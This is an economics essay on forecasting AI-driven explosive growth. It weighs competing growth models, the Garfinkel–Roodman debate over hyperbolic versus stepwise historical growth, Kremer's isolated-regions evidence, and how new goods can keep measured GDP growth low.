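Suppose, for illustration, that two models seem equally credible and each gives an 80% chance of explosive growth once investment can produce AI labor. A historian then finds evidence that is four times as likely under the first model as under the second. The weights move from 50/50 to 80/20, but the average chance stays at 80% because both models give the same figure.

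If the second model gives only a 20% chance, the same discovery changes the forecast:

before: 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%

after: 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%

The forecast moves by the change in weight times the gap between the models' predictions, here 0.3 × 60, or 18 percentage points. Observational equivalence therefore matters only where the models disagree, and there it leaves the forecaster unable to move from 50%.

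When two models give the same forecast, evidence that favors one over the other doesn't change the average, but evidence that favors a third model can. Suppose two models each give an outcome an 80% chance and together have 90% of the weight, while a third gives it a 20% chance and has the other 10%. The weighted average is 74%. If new evidence counts against an assumption that the first two share, and raises the third model's weight to 40%, the average falls to 56%.

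### The same exercise for timing

The models differ more about when growth would become explosive. In the earlier example of two fully automated economies with the same returns to research, growth took 27 years to rise from 10% to 30% in one and 87 years in the other. If we ignore physical limits, explosive growth is certain in both models, so the weights we give them don't affect whether it happens. But moving the weights from 50/50 to 80/20 in favor of the faster model shortens the average wait from 57 years to 39 and raises the chance of explosive growth within 40 years from 50% to 80%.

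The probability is more useful than the average of 57 years, because neither model predicts an explosion at that point. Unfortunately, a century of steady growth can't show which of the two models is right.

Other evidence about timing is easier to get. Davidson used Roodman's hyperbolic model, which extends the long-run trend, to predict the first year of 30% growth. The median was 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065. But models of this kind typically imply that the world economy should already be growing by about 7% a year, twice its actual rate. Davidson built a version that starts from the actual rate and keeps the same tendency to accelerate, and it predicts a date about 40 years later. Two decades of growth statistics therefore changed the date more than most arguments about ancient history could.

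### Whether growth rose smoothly or in steps

Ancient history could still affect how much weight each model gets, because the models offer different explanations for why growth sped up. Ben Garfinkel's essay *Does economic history point toward a singularity* (2020) examines the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the world economy from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) had found this pattern in estimates of world population, which should follow output closely when most people live near subsistence.

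Garfinkel found very little support for the claim, mainly because the data are so poor. Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE seem to come from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. Small errors in such figures can create or remove an acceleration. Kremer puts the world's population at 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and 545 million in 1600. On these figures, annual growth roughly doubles, from 0.037% before the year 1 to 0.073% after it. Another series in the same paper has about 300 million people in the year 1. If that figure replaces 170 million, growth slows slightly, from 0.043% to 0.037%.

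Roodman replied to Garfinkel in the comments, and part of the disagreement turned out to be about what counts as hyperbolic growth. Both use an equation of the form

growth rate = constant × size^B

If B is 0, growth is exponential, and if B is 1, the growth rate rises in proportion to size, as Kremer claimed. With a B of 0.5, a tenfold larger population grows about three times as fast. Garfinkel's estimate of B from population data up to 1700 has a confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. That excludes Kremer's value, but Roodman pointed out that any B above 0 eventually leads to infinite output, so the early data are compatible with both exponential and hyperbolic growth. Roodman's own estimate is 0.55, but it uses data from the last few centuries, when everyone agrees that growth sped up.

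Garfinkel leans toward a different explanation, in which growth went from slow to fast over a few centuries because some barrier fell. Most of the prominent economic historians Garfinkel has read favor an explanation of this kind. If the number of people producing ideas were decisive, it would be odd that the Industrial Revolution began in Britain rather than China, which was similarly advanced and had about 30 times as many people. Historians typically think Chinese technology hardly progressed in the same period.

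Roodman accepts that "growth accelerations may be best seen as episodic." Roodman's model, fitted to data up to 1700, gave only about a 10% chance of world output reaching its actual 1820 level. But Roodman knows of no simple theory that produces such episodes. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, objected that a model with several separate growth rates has more numbers to adjust, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. Christiano also thought that growth since 1500 looks like continuous acceleration, but Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries would look much the same.

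The Cold Takes post *A note on historical economic growth* describes the past data as a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. That seems about right, so the exchange should change the weights only a little in either direction.

Even if growth has risen in steps, it could accelerate again. If the growth rate has jumped twice, Garfinkel thinks the chance of at least one more jump should be above 50%. The chance that it comes soon depends on whether we count years or doublings of output. Two jumps in 12,000 years suggest less than a 2% chance per century. But Christiano expects accelerations to come at a pace set by the current growth rate, which means counting doublings. World output has doubled only about 15 times since farming began, and at 3% growth it would double more than four times in the next century. By that count, the chance of a jump within a century is roughly 40%.

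### Kremer's isolated regions

The histories of isolated regions offer another kind of evidence on whether larger populations produce more ideas. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut several parts of the world off from one another. Kremer assumed that these regions began with similar technology and population density, so larger regions had more people. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have had more advanced technology by 1500, when regular contact resumed.

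The larger regions were indeed more advanced. The Old World led, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, and then Australia, whose people were hunter-gatherers. The people of Tasmania, an island slightly smaller than Ireland, lacked boomerangs, spear-throwers and tools with handles, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On tiny Flinders Island, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

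Kremer also set the model's parameters to match the Old World and calculated how densely people should have settled the other regions.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² in 1500 | Predicted by Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |
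| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | no prediction |

The model is close for Australia and Tasmania, but it predicts less than a sixth of the actual density in the Americas. Kremer suggests that part of the gap comes from poor population estimates and from treating sub-Saharan Africa as part of the Old World despite very limited contact across the Sahara.

If population had no effect on technology, the chance that the four inhabited regions' technology levels would follow the order of their size is 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included. Even without Flinders Island, someone who began with equal confidence in Kremer's theory and in pure chance should end up about 96% confident in the theory. But Davidson notes that Eurasia seems to have had more plants and animals suitable for farming than Australia did, which might have been enough to give it an earlier start. A theory based on crops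 and animals could predict nearly the same order, so this evidence should barely change how likely we think Kremer's theory is relative to that one.

The test is still useful because it compares societies that couldn't copy one another. A small country like Belgium can grow rich on ideas from abroad, so comparing modern countries reveals little about whether population matters. The evidence supports a link between people and ideas, but five regions aren't enough to measure its strength, which a forecast about AI researchers depends on.

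### Why steps or institutions weaken the case

If the ideas feedback loop drove past growth, AI labor could speed up growth by replacing the part of the loop that broke in the demographic transition. There is less reason to expect this if growth rose in separate steps. On this view, growth stayed slow for thousands of years even though labor could be accumulated throughout the farming era. Growth rose when something else changed, and making it possible to accumulate labor again would not repeat that change.

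One candidate is energy. Garfinkel points out that before people burned coal on a large scale, most of the energy for making or moving things came from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned. Another candidate is the incentive to invent. In the historian Robert Allen's account, a trade boom made English wages unusually high while coal was unusually cheap, so it was profitable to develop labor-saving machines. If he is right, scarce labor encouraged invention, so England's experience is a poor precedent for growth driven by abundant AI labor.

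Institutions are a third candidate. North Korea may have grown only about a tenth as fast as South Korea for much of its history, although the two countries had much else in common. If laws and property rights can hold back growth that much, adding AI workers might achieve little in a country that prevented firms from using them well.

Roodman replies that economists' measure of technology already includes institutions, and that more people can mean more societies trying different arrangements. This is plausible for the past, but a billion AI workers in one country would not add societies. Garfinkel also doubts that institutions improve by accumulating ideas the way tools do.

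Even so, a believer in steps can expect AI to bring explosive growth. The argument that an economy could copy its factories along with their workers doesn't depend on ancient history, and AI could itself be the next step. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that a believer in steps puts the chance of explosive growth given AI labor at 50%, and a believer in the ideas loop puts it at 80%. Cutting the weight on the loop from 70% to 30%, with the rest on steps, would lower the forecast from 71% to 59%.

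Another open question is why growth stopped accelerating. Research may have become much harder in the twentieth century, with falling birth rates mattering less. Davidson compares Jones's estimate for the last 10,000 years, which corresponds to a research difficulty, β, of 0.5, with a modern estimate of about 3. In the models Davidson examined, growth at either value accelerates if labor is accumulable and stays exponential if population grows at a fixed rate. This is a good reason to attribute the change to the demographic transition, but only for someone who already accepts those models.

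### An argument for people who trust no model

Davidson also offers an "ignorance story". Growth has risen greatly in the past, and if we don't know why, we shouldn't rule out another large rise. People before 1400 who dismissed any growth rate outside the range they had seen would have been wrong, and so would people before 1900. A skeptic who wants to rule out explosive growth has to reject every theory that makes it plausible, which is hard to do without knowing why growth rose before.

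The argument is sound, but it doesn't justify a high probability of growth reaching 30% a year. The richest countries have gone 150 years without a lasting break in their growth. Given that record, Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate an event's chances from how often it has happened before, gives a rough estimate of about a one-third chance of a break by 2100. That break could be a slowdown, and most possible accelerations would fall far short of 30% a year.

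Davidson acknowledges that firms have automated a great deal of production and research since 1900 and that growth has not sped up. A skeptic can reasonably count this as evidence that further automation won't have a dramatic effect. Davidson answers that the tasks still done by humans held growth back, and that full automation would leave no such tasks. Both views predict steady growth up to now, so the historical record barely helps to choose between them. It is much stronger evidence against the view that partial automation will cause explosive growth.

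More specific signs might appear before an explosion, just as manufacturing grew much faster than the rest of the economy before the Industrial Revolution noticeably affected GDP. Davidson describes seven tests by the economist William Nordhaus, who looked for similar signs in American data on productivity, wages and capital. Five suggested that the economy was not moving toward explosive growth, and the other two suggested that it was, but so slowly that explosive growth would not arrive until around 2100. Because the data stop in the early 2010s, Davidson used them to lower the probability of explosive growth before 2040, but not after 2050.

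### When production explodes but GDP doesn't

A correct model of production might still give a poor forecast of official GDP. Statisticians calculate real GDP growth by averaging the growth rates of different goods, weighted by each good's share of spending. *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (Trammell, 2025) shows how this method can affect measured growth when new goods appear.

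Suppose people can buy only ordinary goods, and production grows by 2% a year. A technological advance then automates all production and makes a new medical treatment possible. For 14 years, productivity grows by 30% a year in both ordinary goods and treatments. People have enough ordinary goods, so they put all the extra capacity into treatments, and by the end they spend $66 on treatments for every dollar on ordinary goods. GDP grows by 30% a year throughout.

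Progress on treatments then stops, while the output of ordinary goods begins to double every year. Each doubling also halves their price, so in Trammell's example they continue to receive one dollar in every 67. GDP growth is now

(1/67) × 100% + (66/67) × 0% = 1.5% a year

After ten years, people have about 1,000 times as many ordinary goods, but GDP has risen by only 16%. If nobody had invented the treatment, GDP would have doubled every year, even though people would have been worse off.

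This resembles the problem of weak links, except that people no longer have to do any of the work. Measured growth is slow because people spend most of their money on something whose production has stopped improving. In the example, GDP first grows explosively for 14 years. But Trammell argues that a succession of new goods could keep GDP from ever growing fast, even if the output of every good eventually grew rapidly.

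In a comment on Trammell's post, Jess Riedel thinks the result comes from the assumptions about what people want and has little to do with automation or new goods. Past inventions also changed what people bought, so Riedel considers past growth a reasonable guide and expects advanced AI to raise GDP quickly, as long as some people have nearly unlimited wants. In Trammell's example, though, the same advance brings both automation and the new good, so a sudden change in spending then would not be a coincidence.

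The problem also affects comparisons with the distant past. Before the Industrial Revolution, economies grew mostly by producing more of the same food and clothing for more people, so a growing population was a fair sign of growing output. An automated economy with a stable human population would probably spend its wealth on new kinds of goods and services, so GDP might not accelerate as it did before, even if AI labor revived the old feedback loop.

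Recent statistics may be a poor guide to technology for a similar reason. *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2023) explains stable GDP growth with a constant number of new goods introduced each year, without assuming that the quantity, quality or variety of goods rises exponentially. If that is right, 150 years of steady GDP growth doesn't show that technology improved at a steady exponential rate.

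Using fixed prices would not solve the problem. In Riedel's example, a transistor cost about $1,000 in 1949. The world now makes almost 10^21 transistors a year, and at the 1949 price they would be worth roughly ten billion times today's world output.

Trammell does not think any of this is a strong reason to expect slow GDP growth, and he thinks it much more likely than not that sufficiently advanced AI would eventually push growth above 10% a year. But a forecaster who cares about what an economy can physically do could follow Riedel's suggestion and measure something like energy use. Most growth models treat output as a single good that people can turn into machines or AI workers, so a rapid rise in chips, robots and power stations would support those models' predictions even if official GDP grew by 1.5% a year.
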